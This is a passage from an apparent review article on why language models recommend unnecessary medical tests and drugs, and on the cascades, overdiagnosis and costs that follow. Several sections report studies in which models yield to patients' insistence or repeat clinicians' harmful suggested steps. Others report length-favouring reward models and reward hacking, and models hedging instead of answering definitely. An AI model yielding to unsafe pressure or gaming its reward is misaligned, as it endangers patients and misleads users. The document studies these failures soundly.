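K Health paid for the study, and its employees extracted and analysed the records and conducted the adjudication. Researchers from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and interpreted the data. Company staff were therefore judging their own company's product, and the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. This could easily have biased a ten-point difference in the product's favour.

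The selection of visits helped the 2024 system too. The system withheld its full recommendations when it was unsure whether the patient needed emergency care, and the study left out those 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records. The study also covered only symptoms for which earlier work had found the system accurate. Doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, so it is unclear how often they looked at them. Any doctor who followed the suggestions would have made the doctors' recommendations look more like the AI's.

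For language models, the study is useful mainly as evidence about reference standards. It shows that when an AI system's plan differs from a doctor's, the AI is often not wrong. It provides little evidence about whether a chatbot would hold back in the same way, because the system in the study was trained on what telehealth doctors order, so it learned how often they order nothing. It also chooses from a limited set of options instead of writing freely.

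### Reconciling the rates

The studies conflict partly because they count unnecessary care differently, so a model could do well in one and badly in another even if it behaved the same way in both. The Annals study measures how often models recommended one particular kind of unnecessary care, while other studies measure how often a plan contained at least one unnecessary item. Suppose a model considers several tests, none of which the patient needs, and independently recommends each with a probability of 5.4%. It will recommend at least one test to 46% of patients if it considers 11 tests, and to 79% if it considers 28. Those figures are close to the lowest and highest rates that TechTarget gave for the NEJM AI visits in which the doctor had ordered no tests.

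But this explanation holds only if the models are as permissive about the other tests as they were on average in the Annals study. On the 13 less disputed topics, the average error rate was probably below 1%, and at that rate a model that considered 28 tests would recommend an unnecessary one for only about 19% of patients. If so, the number of tests considered can't explain the high rates by itself, and the models must be more likely to recommend some tests than others.

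The most likely candidates are the routine blood tests that models often added in the NEJM AI study, such as the blood count and the thyroid test. If a model recommended each of those five tests as often as the Annals models recommended an unnecessary ECG, and did so independently, 81% of patients would get at least one. The tests tend to be ordered together, so the real figure would be lower. Like a routine blood panel, an ECG for a low-risk adult is cheap, painless and hard to rule out for any given person. However, five medical societies advise against scanning a recently strained back, in nearly the same words.

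This suggests that models hold back where there is a well-known rule against a test or treatment. The models were almost certainly trained on the Choosing Wisely lists and many articles about them, so the Annals study may have partly measured how well they remember and apply famous rules. The paired scenarios show that the models applied the rules with some care and did not object to every scan. The scenarios do not show how the models would handle tests that no medical society has singled out.

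The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Error rates differ greatly between topics, but the study included the ECG and the thyroid ultrasound because Choosing Wisely recommendations cover them. Being on a list was therefore not enough to stop the models. Routine blood work is also on a list, at least in Canada. Whether the rule is precise and undisputed may matter more. "No imaging in the first six weeks without red flags" is easier to apply than a general warning against routine blood tests, which doesn't define what counts as routine.

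The yes-or-no format has less support as an explanation. *Sense and Sensitivity* used it and found overburden in most of its models, although three of the five were from 2024. The emergency department study by Williams and colleagues also used yes-or-no questions, and its GPT models, now long superseded, recommended too much imaging and too many antibiotics. However, Gourabathina and colleagues asked whether the patient should get any test, scan, referral or other resource. A "yes" could refer to many different things, so the question is more like a request for a plan than a question about one scan. How narrow the question is may matter more than whether the answer has to be yes or no.

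Some evidence suggests that how a prompt is phrased matters in general. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared models' answers with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on screening and other preventive care. Some ways of prompting increased agreement. But most disagreements arose because the models avoided definite statements, not because they recommended extra care, so the study is only loosely relevant to unnecessary tests.

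Johnson and Gaissmaier also found that agreement was much better in newer models. This improvement may help explain why some older studies, such as the 2023 trials of GPT-3.5, found so much unnecessary care. It cannot explain the central conflict, because the Annals study and the NEJM AI study appeared in the same month and both tested recent models.

Differences in reference standards explain some of the conflict, but probably not most of it. The virtual urgent care study found that reviewers often preferred the AI's plan when it differed from the doctor's, whereas the NEJM AI study counted every such difference as extra cost. But AI plans that corrected a doctor's oversight made up nearly a fifth of the total, which is too few to explain a threefold gap.

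Differences between models are easier to demonstrate than any of these explanations. In both the Annals study and *Sense and Sensitivity*, some models recommended unnecessary care several times as often as others on the same cases. So a study of one or two chatbots could find that models hold back or that they recommend too much, depending on which ones it tested. Differences between models cannot explain the NEJM AI result either, because all 24 systems in that study recommended more than the doctors did.

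### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No study has tested the same models on the same patients in both ways. A suitable experiment would start with a few hundred patients and have a panel of clinicians rate about 30 possible tests and treatments for each one before any model answered. Half of the items should be on Choosing Wisely lists, and the two halves should be similar in price and in the share of patients who need them. As in the Annals study, each patient should also appear in a second version with added symptoms that justify one of the items, so that a model can't do well by always refusing.

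In separate conversations, each model would then write an open plan, say whether the patient needs any test at all, and say whether the patient needs each of the 30 items, one at a time. The unnecessary items in the open plans would be the most informative. Suppose a model adds a thyroid test to the office worker's plan. If it answers "no" when asked whether she needs one, it had the right judgement but the open request did not elicit it. If it answers "yes", its judgement about thyroid tests is wrong, and a different question would not help.

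Comparing listed and unlisted items would show how much the famous rules matter. If models reject an unnecessary MRI but accept an equally unnecessary unlisted test in the same format, the Annals result will not extend far beyond the lists. If they reject both when asked about each alone but include both in their plans, the lists matter little and the open request is the cause. Asking about a single test may itself suggest that the test is doubtful or that the patient wants it. The researchers could check for this by asking in several ways, including one in which the patient insists on the test.

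The experiment also needs a second group of doctors, which the NEJM AI study lacked, to answer the same questions from the written descriptions alone. If they also ordered about three times as much as the treating doctors had, missing information would explain the NEJM AI gap better than a fault specific to language models. Scoring every plan against both the panel's ratings and the treating doctor's orders would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the reference standard.

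## Why do language models add tests and drugs that the patient does not need?

Experiments show that models add tests and drugs when a patient asks for them or a clinician has already suggested them. There is less evidence about why models add so many when nobody has asked, as in the NEJM AI study. Most explanations for this have only indirect support, and some are conjecture.

### The treatment threshold

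A doctor who isn't sure whether a patient is sick has to decide how likely the disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a formula for this in the 1970s, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain it. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating a sick person and H the harm of treating a healthy one. Over many similar patients, treatment brings an average benefit of pB and an average harm of (1 − p)H. It is worthwhile when

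pB > (1 − p)H, which is the same as p > H/(H + B).

Let H be the harm of treating a patient who does not have the disease, and B the benefit of treating one who does. If H is 1 and B is 9, the doctor should treat only patients whose probability of disease is above H/(H + B), or 10%. If 100 patients each have a 5% chance of the disease, treating them all would bring 45 units of benefit to the 5 who are sick and 95 units of harm to the 95 who are not, so the doctor should treat none of them. But if the doctor gives a missed disease three times its proper weight, B becomes 27, the threshold falls to 1/28, or 3.6%, and the doctor treats all 100. Every patient whose probability of disease is between 3.6% and 10% now receives unnecessary treatment. Giving the harm of needless treatment a third of its proper weight would have the same effect, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of H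 to B.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extends this reasoning to tests. The doctor should neither test nor treat below a "testing threshold", should treat without testing above a higher "test-treatment threshold", and should test only between the two. Suppose a test detects 90% of sick patients, gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy ones, and has a burden of 0.1, a tenth of the harm of needless treatment. Testing is then better than doing nothing when 0.9 × 9 × p is greater than 0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.1, that is, when p is above 2.4%. The table shows how both thresholds change with the weights.

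| Weights | Treat above (no test available) | Test above |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 2.4% |
| Test counted as free | 10% | 1.2% |
| Missed disease weighted three times | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Both distortions | 3.6% | 0.4% |

At the 1% infection rate assumed earlier, the correct weights would put the office worker below the threshold for a blood test for spinal infection. If missed disease were given three times its correct weight, she and everyone else with ordinary back pain would be above it. A moderate distortion in the weights can therefore change the policy from testing none of these patients to testing all of them. That would fit the NEJM AI result, in which most of the extra testing was in visits where the doctor had ordered no tests.

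However, the threshold is an explanatory model, not a measurement of any AI system. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the thresholds this model gives have often been implausibly far from those doctors use, so language models may not follow it either. Researchers could test this by giving a language model a series of cases that state the probability, benefit and harm, and recording the probability at which its recommendation changes.

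Some evidence from outside medicine also counts against the idea that models are generally biased against inaction. *OMIT the Action* (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas and found omission bias, a tendency to favour inaction. The larger open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had omission-bias rates between 0.11 and 0.30. These rates would be lower on a random set of dilemmas, because the ones tested were chosen as likely to reveal the bias. Still, if models do give too much weight to missed diseases, the reason is probably specific to medicine.

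### What the model cannot find out

Missing information, which was also a limitation of the NEJM AI comparison, may cause extra testing. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) points out that a doctor can learn more by talking to the patient, examining her or ordering a test. A model that writes a single plan can't talk to the patient or examine her, so it can only order tests.

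This explanation has indirect support. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reported on a study in which 21 language models worked through clinical cases. Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information, but the models did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing the possible diagnoses. One of the researchers told Medical Economics that this list informs which tests a doctor orders and what the visit costs. The researcher raised but did not answer the question of whether the models had ordered too many tests.

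*Sense and Sensitivity* came closer to a direct experiment. It made patients' messages sound less certain, but the models, some of them from 2024, then added recommendations for one patient and dropped them for another. A better experiment would add information. If a model dropped the office worker's MRI after reading that her reflexes and spine were normal on examination, missing information would be at least part of the cause.

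### No cost for one more item

Doctors have to spend time explaining each extra test, ordering it and dealing with the result. A language model can add another line to a plan with almost no extra computation, and study prompts seldom limit how many it can add. In the threshold model, this is like setting the burden of the test to zero.

In one experiment, models shortened their lists when the prompt described a time limit. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, gave seven models a survey that 137 primary-care doctors had answered in 2017. Answering as doctors similar to these in age, sex and experience, the models rated how likely they were to discuss each of 12 or 13 preventive services with a patient, either in a 40-minute visit or in a 20-minute visit for an acute problem with five minutes left for prevention.

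For one patient, a 50-year-old smoker with poorly controlled diabetes, the median number of services rated as likely fell from 11.5 in the long visit to 4 in the short one. For the second patient, it fell from 9 to 4. These medians include the doctors, who responded to the time limit much as the models did. The remaining services were also more valuable on average. For the first patient, the expected gain per chosen service rose from 1.10 to 1.42 years of life.

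The study included only services that the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends, so it shows that models can leave out less valuable care but not whether they leave out unnecessary care. Instructions to keep costs down also narrowed the gap with doctors in the NEJM AI study, but did not close it.

Limiting the number of items in a plan works only as well as the model can rank them. *Asking the Right Questions* (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models list the information that a primary-care doctor should send to a specialist with an electronic request for advice. The researchers compared the lists with Stanford specialists' templates. OpenAI's o3 included 92.2% of the specialists' items, but its lists were 2.58 times as long. When the researchers cut o3's lists to the same length as the specialists', keeping the top-ranked items, coverage fell to 60.4%. They had tuned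 the prompt with an automated grader that penalised both omissions and excess length, so the long lists were not simply due to a prompt that asked for everything.

In a further test on 20 new topics, doctors on the research team rated 96.2% of o3's items as appropriate but only 73.1% as necessary. The items were requests for information, not orders for a patient, so this is indirect evidence about management plans. But the problem is much like the office worker's, since most of the unnecessary items were still medically appropriate.

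### Habits from medical writing

Textbooks, exam questions and case reports tend to list every test that a doctor might consider. They seldom describe ordinary visits in which the doctor orders nothing. A model trained on this material might therefore plan a full work-up for every complaint.

Some evidence suggests that models learn doctors' habits. Avnat and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.83 between the models' rankings of preventive services and the doctors'. When the great majority of doctors agreed about whether to discuss a service, the models made the same choice 94% of the time. The models also exaggerated doctors' neglect of advice about diet, exercise and weight. In short visits, 38% of doctors rated this advice highly, compared with 8.8% of the simulated doctors. This category includes advice to keep moving, the most useful item in the office worker's short plan.

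Imitation alone can't explain the cost gap, though. A model that copied doctors accurately would order about as much care as they do, not three times as much. Imitation could explain the gap if medical writing is more exhaustive than medical practice and models follow the writing, which is plausible but still conjecture. K Health's system, which learned from real telehealth orders, was fairly restrained with drugs, but it differs from a language model in too many other ways to settle the question. A fairer comparison would train two copies of one model, one on textbook cases and the other on complete visit records, including visits in which the doctor ordered nothing.

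### Training that rewards length

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People tend to rate longer answers higher, and reward models learn this pattern, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

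*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on older models by Singhal and colleagues, in which a reward based only on answer length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. It also cites 2024 work showing that GPT-4, now an old model, preferred wordy answers when judging responses, so replacing human raters with automated ones doesn't necessarily remove the preference for length.

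Training can still make newer models write longer answers than necessary. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a common form of reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). A modified method kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the model's score on a test of chat quality from 77.2 to 92.8. Much of the added length was therefore unnecessary for better answers.

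However, not every reward model scores longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models could pick the correct solution to school mathematics problems over an incorrect one. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was wordy but only 49.5% of the time when it was concise. The four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise (75% to 85%) than when it was wordy (56% to 71%). These results may not apply to medical plans, because a short solution to a problem with a definite answer can be visibly complete, while a short medical plan might look careless.

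Experiments have shown that training can lengthen answers, but the link between longer answers and unnecessary care is conjecture. The extra words might explain why the office worker doesn't need a scan. The yes-or-no studies also found unnecessary care, even though their format didn't reward length. Researchers could check for the link by counting the tests and drugs in a model's plans before and after preference training. They could do the same for training on rubric scores, which might encourage extra items if a rubric gives points for correct additions and doesn't subtract any for irrelevant ones.

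### Avoiding a definite "no"

A model that avoids definite statements may leave a test in the plan as something to "consider" or "discuss with your doctor". *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* provides the best evidence of this habit. Johnson and Gaissmaier turned all 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force into questions from simulated users, such as a 70-year-old man who has smoked and asks about screening for an enlarged aorta. They asked 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026, with three models in both rounds. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the official advice.

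The Task Force gives each service a grade. The table shows how often the models' answers matched its advice.

| Grade | Meaning | 2025 round (mostly pre-2025 models) | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recommended, substantial benefit | 85% | 93% |
| B | Recommended, moderate benefit | 73% | 84% |
| C | Small benefit, decide case by case | 92% | 95% |
| D | Recommended against | 62% | 83% |
| I | Not enough evidence to judge | 28% | 41% |

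In 2026, the models' answers matched advice against a service (grade D) less often than the strongest advice in favour of one (grade A). A tendency to avoid advising against services would produce this pattern, but a mismatch on a grade D service doesn't mean that the model recommended it, because the answer may have been noncommittal. Agreement was highest for grade C, where the official advice is to weigh the patient's wishes and the doctor's judgement, and lowest for grade I, where a correct answer has to say that the evidence is insufficient.

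The judging model classified 84.7% of the answers in the 2026 round as equivocal or as encouraging the user to seek more information or advice. When the researchers removed a statement from the prompt that the user wanted only "non-binding, hypothetical advice", the share fell to 50.8%, but the best model's agreement with the Task Force stayed at 87.8%.

The models also did better when the format required a definite answer. In 2026, they matched the Task Force 79.7% of the time when asked to assign a letter grade, compared with 67.7% for their written advice. The two best models matched 134 of the 142 grades. So the models could often give the right judgement even when their written advice obscured it.

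The study therefore demonstrates hedging, but only indirect evidence suggests that hedging contributes to unnecessary care. A sentence such as "ask your doctor whether you need a thyroid test" is not an order, but it could still lead the office worker to book an appointment.

### Caution about liability

One conjecture is that language models imitate defensive medicine because their training text includes the notes of doctors who were protecting themselves from lawsuits. A model can't practise defensive medicine in the usual sense, since nobody can sue it for missing a cancer. Another conjecture is that companies train their models to be cautious to protect their own reputations.

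Better evidence concerns doctors, though some of it is opinion. In *Patient Agency in Imaging*, a small survey, 55% of radiologists thought general practitioners granted patients' requests for scans because they feared being sued over a missed diagnosis. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, argue that agreeing with AI could become a new way for doctors to protect themselves.

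They compare the blame a doctor can expect for agreeing with the AI and for disagreeing with it. Suppose a doctor who rejects correct advice bears the full blame, while one who follows wrong advice bears a share s of it. If the AI is right with probability p, agreeing is safer for the doctor when (1 − p)s is less than p, or p > s/(1 + s). If s is one half, the doctor would be legally safer following a system that was right only 34% of the time. This is a legal argument based on assumed shares of blame, not a measurement of doctors' behaviour. It would explain why a doctor might keep an unnecessary test that a model suggested, but not why the model suggested it.

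### What the clinician has already suggested

Doctors who consult a model often include their own ideas in the question. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the answer, using 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024. Each version first worked from the case alone. It then received the same case with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

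Despite that instruction, the share of plans that included at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%, averaged over all versions, including the older ones. The researchers counted the steps that each plan shared with the expert's, so a model that kept its whole list and added the expert's steps would have produced the same rise as one that reconsidered its plan.

The researchers then replaced the expert's input with that of a simulated inexperienced clinician, whose list of diagnoses left out the correct one and whose next steps were plausible but potentially harmful. Clinicians had rated how severe the harm from each step could be. On average, the models repeated 58.4% of the mildly harmful steps and 32.1% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of 20 runs. The shares repeated in more than half of the runs were 21.8% and 5.3%. These averages include the two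 models from 2024, which performed worst. Gemini 3 Pro was among the most resistant, but at its high reasoning setting it still repeated 39.0% of the mildly harmful steps at least once.

The clinician's apparent confidence was part of the cause. In another experiment with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers added a statement of doubt, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", described the user as inexperienced, or did both. The share of mildly harmful steps that the models repeated in most runs fell from 23.2% to 2.8%. GPT-5 remained vulnerable to some of the more dangerous suggestions.

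This is strong evidence of a causal effect because only the clinician's input changed while the cases stayed the same. The steps were harmful, not just unnecessary, but a model would probably repeat a suggestion for a needless blood test at least as readily, since most versions repeated milder steps more often than severe ones. If the office worker's doctor writes "I'm thinking of an MRI, what else should I do?", the model's plan may include the scan as if it were an independent second opinion.

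### What the patient asks for

Patients can steer a model in the same way. *SycoEval-EM* ran 1,425 simulated emergency consultations with 19 models, three of them from before 2025. Some patients asked for CT scans or opioids, and others asked for antibiotics for viral sinusitis. The models gave in to 37.9% of the antibiotic requests. Each prompt included the relevant guideline, so a missing guideline doesn't explain why the models gave in.

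The models gave in about equally often (35% to 39%) whether patients expressed fear, persisted, told stories about friends or made claims about scientific studies. The rate varied far more between models, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 100% for Mistral Medium 3.1. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to 52% of requests for CT scans.

Every patient in that study applied pressure, so it has no baseline. Joy and Farhan (2026) provide one in *MedPRESS*, using 600 scripted conversations in which the patient begins with a question and then argues for an unsafe belief in four further messages. They tested 20 models, most of them small or open-weight and six of them from 2024. The models agreed with the unsafe belief in 5.9% of their first answers. The figure rose to 58.5% after the patient appealed to personal experience and to 75.7% by the last message. GPT-5.4-Mini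 did much better than most, agreeing with the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its answers over the whole conversation. The messages always came in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of a particular argument from the effect of repetition.

Doctors also yield to patients' requests. *A cross-sectional study examining the role of doctors' trust in patients' requests* notes that research has consistently linked patients' demands for antibiotics to a higher chance of a prescription. *SycoEval-EM* suggests that models yield because training on human approval may teach them to agree with the user. That is a reasonable guess, but the study did not compare models before and after such training.

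Models also yield to patients who want less care. In a third of the *MedPRESS* conversations, a patient with worrying symptoms argued against seeking help, and the models gave in most readily in these conversations. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, anxious wording from simulated patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm mostly moved chatbots' advice away from the specialists' consensus. A model that yields to patients could recommend a scan the office worker doesn't need because she insists on one, or agree that a patient with cauda equina syndrome can stay home because he insists he has only strained his back.

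## What do unnecessary recommendations cost patients and health systems?

Researchers have measured what AI systems recommend and how much it would cost, but have hardly begun to measure what happens to patients afterwards. One experiment also measured how often an unsupported diagnosis passes from an AI-written note into a later AI summary. The evidence on cascades, overdiagnosis, drug reactions, worry and lost time comes from care that doctors ordered, so applying it to AI advice is an inference.

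Once a patient has had a test, it is fairly safe to apply figures for doctor-ordered tests to model-suggested ones, because a false alarm does not depend on who suggested the test. The figures may even understate the problem. In the NEJM AI study, the models added most of their tests in visits where the doctor had ordered none. Those patients were probably less likely to be ill than the patients doctors do test, so a larger share of their positive results would be false alarms. The inference is weaker for tests that have only been suggested, because a clinician or patient first has to act on the suggestion.

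### How a healthy person gets an abnormal result

The comprehensive metabolic panel, one of the five tests that models most often added, includes 14 values. Laboratories usually set the normal range for each value to cover 95% of healthy people, so the other 5% get a flag although nothing is wrong with them. If the values were independent, 49% of healthy people (0.95¹⁴) would get no flags and 51% would get at least one. Adding a blood count with eight values would raise that share to 68%. The true shares are lower because the values are partly linked. For example, two measures of kidney function tend to rise together.

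A positive result for a rare disease is often false, as with the inflammation markers for back pain. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of 10,000 patients, 100 are sick and 90 of them test positive. So do 495 of the 9,900 healthy patients, which means only 90 of the 585 positive results, about 15%, are correct. If the disease affected one patient in 1,000, fewer than 2% would be correct.

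Doctors usually repeat a positive test. If the errors on the two tests were independent, 81 sick patients and about 25 healthy ones would test positive again, so 77% of the second positives would be correct. But the errors are often linked. A healthy woman whose calcium is always slightly above the normal range will be flagged again next week. Her doctor must then either ignore two abnormal results or look for a cause, and a scan or referral is easier to defend.

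### Electrocardiograms in healthy people

One well-documented cascade starts with an ECG, one of the tests that the models in the Annals study most often recommended unnecessarily. In *Association of Low-Value Testing With Subsequent Health Care Use and Clinical Outcomes*, Bouck, Calzavara and colleagues (2020) used insurance claims from Ontario to follow adults at low risk of heart disease after an annual check-up. About 11% of them had an ECG within 30 days, although Choosing Wisely advises against it. The researchers paired 122,843 patients who had an ECG with patients who did not, matching them on characteristics such as age, sex, income, region and the kind of doctor they saw.

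The table shows how many patients in 10,000 had each event. The first four rows cover the next 90 days and the last three cover a year.

| Event | With ECG | Without ECG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echocardiogram (ultrasound scan of the heart) | 712 | 164 | 4.4 |
| Cardiac stress test | 584 | 138 | 4.2 |
| Visit to a cardiologist | 270 | 77 | 3.5 |
| Cardiac catheterisation | 24 | 9 | 2.6 |
| Coronary revascularisation (a stent or bypass) | 25 | 16 | 1.6 |
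| Hospital admission | 345 | 350 | 1.0 |
| Death | 14 | 15 | 0.9 |

For each additional patient who had a revascularisation, about 61 additional patients had an echocardiogram. The extra procedures did not clearly save lives. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of deaths was 0.72 to 1.09, so for every 10,000 patients the ECGs might have prevented up to four deaths or caused up to one. A year of follow-up is also too short to show every benefit of opening a blocked artery.

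The cascade seldom injures anyone directly. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Lown Right Care* reports severe adverse reactions in 1.7% of catheterisations, in which a doctor threads a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart. At that rate, the 15 extra catheterisations per 10,000 patients would cause about one severe reaction for every 39,000 ECGs. The risk to one patient is tiny, but a chatbot that recommended an ECG by default could reach far more than 39,000 people.

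Matching did not remove every difference between the groups. Bouck and colleagues also studied low-risk patients who had chest X-rays. These patients were about twice as likely to die within a year as the patients they were matched with (0.21% against 0.11%). Women who had unnecessary cervical smears were 42% less likely to die than the women they were matched with. An X-ray is very unlikely to double the risk of death, and a smear cannot nearly halve it within a year. Doctors probably X-rayed some patients because they seemed unwell, and the women who had smears were probably healthier to begin with. Similar differences could account for part of the ECG cascade, though they are unlikely to explain a fourfold increase in heart scans.

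In an earlier study of 3.6 million Ontario adults, patients who had an ECG were five times more likely to have further cardiac care, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ECGs Common in Low-Risk Patients After Annual Health Exam* (2017). Harskamp's *Electrocardiographic screening in primary care for cardiovascular disease risk and atrial fibrillation* (2019) describes the outcomes of the two groups as no different, but it gives revascularisation rates of 0.20% in the ECG group and 0.04% in the other group. That fivefold difference fell to 1.6-fold in the matched study, so much of it probably came from differences between the patients who had the test and those who didn't.

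In the earlier study, individual doctors ordered ECGs for between 1% and 95% of their patients. Differences between patients can hardly explain such a range, so whether a healthy person had an ECG must often have depended on the doctor's habits. If a model has a tendency to order or omit a test, that tendency will affect its advice to every user.

### What the follow-up costs

An unnecessary test can lead to further care that costs much more than the test itself. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) studied 110,183 Medicare patients without known heart disease who had cataract surgery. Guidelines advise against routine tests before this operation, but 11.3% of the patients had an ECG. Of those, 15.9% had at least one further test, visit or treatment that could have resulted from the ECG.

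Many of those patients would have had the extra care even without the ECG. After subtracting the rate among patients who had no ECG, the researchers attributed between 5 and 11 events per 100 patients to the test. The lower figure leaves out heart tests done before the surgery, since doctors might have planned these anyway. The additional care cost up to $565 per patient, while the ECG cost about $50. Across Medicare, the additional care cost roughly $35 million a year and the ECGs $3.3 million.

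A second study by the same group found much smaller costs. Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing*, followed 75,275 healthy Medicare patients after a yearly check-up. A routine ECG led to about 6 extra events per 100 patients, which is within the range found in the cataract study, but these events cost about $10 per patient. The patients were healthier than those in the cataract study, and the $10 leaves out hospital admissions, which were too rare to price reliably. The follow-up to an unnecessary ECG may therefore cost less than half as much as the ECG or more than ten times as much, depending largely on the patients and on whether the total includes hospital care.

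The second study also covered thyroid-stimulating hormone, another of the five tests that models most often added. Patients who had this test had slightly fewer follow-up events than the others, and the extra cost was two cents. Some tests in the models' routine panel may therefore waste little more than their own price. The size of the cascades from blood counts and metabolic panels, two of the most common additions, is unknown. The researchers did not measure them because insurance claims could not link later care to those tests specifically enough. An abnormal white cell count, for example, can lead to many kinds of follow-up care.

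### Findings that would never have caused harm

Further tests can sometimes reveal a false positive, but overdiagnosis is harder to recognise because the diagnosis is correct. After treatment for a small cancer, no doctor can tell whether it would ever have grown enough to cause harm, because a patient who does well appears to have been cured.

Population statistics can reveal overdiagnosis. In *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis*, Bandovas, Leal and colleagues (2022) describe how ultrasound screening in South Korea led to a 15-fold rise in diagnoses of papillary thyroid cancer, while the death rate stayed the same. If the true number of cancers did not change, about 93% of the later diagnoses came from the extra screening. The review also cites an estimate that 99.7% to 99.9% of the country's thyroid cancer diagnoses were overdiagnosis. That estimate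 is hard to reconcile with a 15-fold rise, because it implies that nearly all the cancers doctors found before the screening were harmless too.

If 1,000 people had their thyroid removed for a harmless cancer, about 110 would have damage to the glands that control calcium, about 20 would have paralysed vocal cords, and none would benefit.

This example is relevant to AI advice because the models in the Annals study did worst on ultrasound for small thyroid nodules. Bandovas and colleagues report that about 16% of CT and MRI images in the United States show a nodule by chance, presumably counting only scans that include the neck. An unnecessary CT scan can therefore reveal a nodule, and a second unnecessary recommendation can then lead to a biopsy.

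Scans that cover more of the body show more abnormalities. In a study of 1,192 people who had whole-body CT to screen for cancer, 86% had at least one abnormal finding, the average was 2.8 findings per person, and 37% were advised to have further investigation.

A scan of the office worker with back pain would most likely show a worn or bulging disc. Bandovas and colleagues cite studies that found disc abnormalities in up to 97% of people without symptoms. Because these abnormalities are nearly as common in people without pain as in people with it, finding one would do almost nothing to explain why her back hurts. It could still change how she thinks about her back and lead her to avoid lifting or exercise, although staying active is the treatment she needs. Radiologists also interpret back scans very differently, and even the same radiologist can read them inconsistently, so a second opinion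 might add another diagnosis instead of confirming or ruling out the first.

The definition of an "abnormal" result can also change. In the late 1990s, professional societies lowered the threshold for high total cholesterol from 240 to 200 milligrams per decilitre, which made 42 million more Americans eligible for treatment. A lipid panel is one of the five tests that models commonly add, and whether a healthy adult's result counts as abnormal depends partly on the threshold experts have set.

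### Side effects, resistance and interactions

Unneeded drugs can harm patients directly, even when they don't lead to further tests or treatments. Antibiotics commonly cause diarrhoea and rashes. More rarely, they cause severe allergic reactions or an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that multiplies when an antibiotic kills competing bacteria. Antibiotics don't treat viral infections, so a patient who takes them for one runs these risks for no benefit.

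In the earlier hypothetical emergency department, the cautious model gave needless antibiotics to 280 more patients than the doctor did. If one in ten of them got diarrhoea from the drug, that would be 28 more cases.

This comparison leaves out antibiotic resistance. Each course of antibiotics kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply and spread, so other people bear part of the harm. The treatment threshold H/(H + B) counts only the benefit and harm to the patient. A prescription can meet this threshold and still be bad for the population, particularly when the expected benefit to the patient is small.

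Drug interactions become more likely as a patient takes more drugs. A patient who takes n drugs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, which is 10 pairs for five drugs and 21 for seven. Most pairs are harmless, but some are dangerous. The antibiotic clarithromycin can raise the level of the cholesterol drug simvastatin enough to damage muscle. Ibuprofen could cause serious bleeding in a 78-year-old who takes the blood thinner warfarin, although it suits the 40-year-old office worker. The general-purpose models in the NEJM AI study recommended nearly twice as many new drugs as the doctors, so their plans would create more pairs that might interact.

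No one has counted side effects from these extra recommendations. The patients in the NEJM AI study had already received their doctors' care, and the patients in the chatbot consultations were healthy people acting out an illness, so nobody took a drug because a model recommended it. Estimating the harm would require knowing which drugs the models added, for which patients, and how many of those patients took them.

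### Worry and lost time

Bandovas and colleagues list several harms of overuse, including stress while waiting for results, the effect of being labelled ill, absence from work and strain on relationships. There is much less evidence about how often these harms occur. Harskamp found that most studies of routine ECGs documented harms such as emotional distress poorly. The best studies of cascades use insurance claims, which record an echocardiogram but not the patient's worry before it.

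Unnecessary recommendations also take time from the visit. If a doctor has five minutes left for prevention and spends a minute on each of three suggested blood tests, explaining why it is unnecessary, only two minutes remain for smoking or blood pressure. Ordering the tests may be quicker, but then someone has to review the results and explain any abnormal ones. No study has measured how much time AI suggestions take, and the amount will depend on how long the plans are and whether the patient has already read them. A patient who arrives with a chatbot's list of nine items may reasonably expect an answer on each.

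### Unsupported diagnoses in AI-written notes

An unnecessary suggestion can also remain in the medical record. Doctors increasingly use language models to write and summarise notes, so one model may read what another wrote. In November 2026, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested whether an unsupported diagnosis that a model had added would pass into a later summary (*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*).

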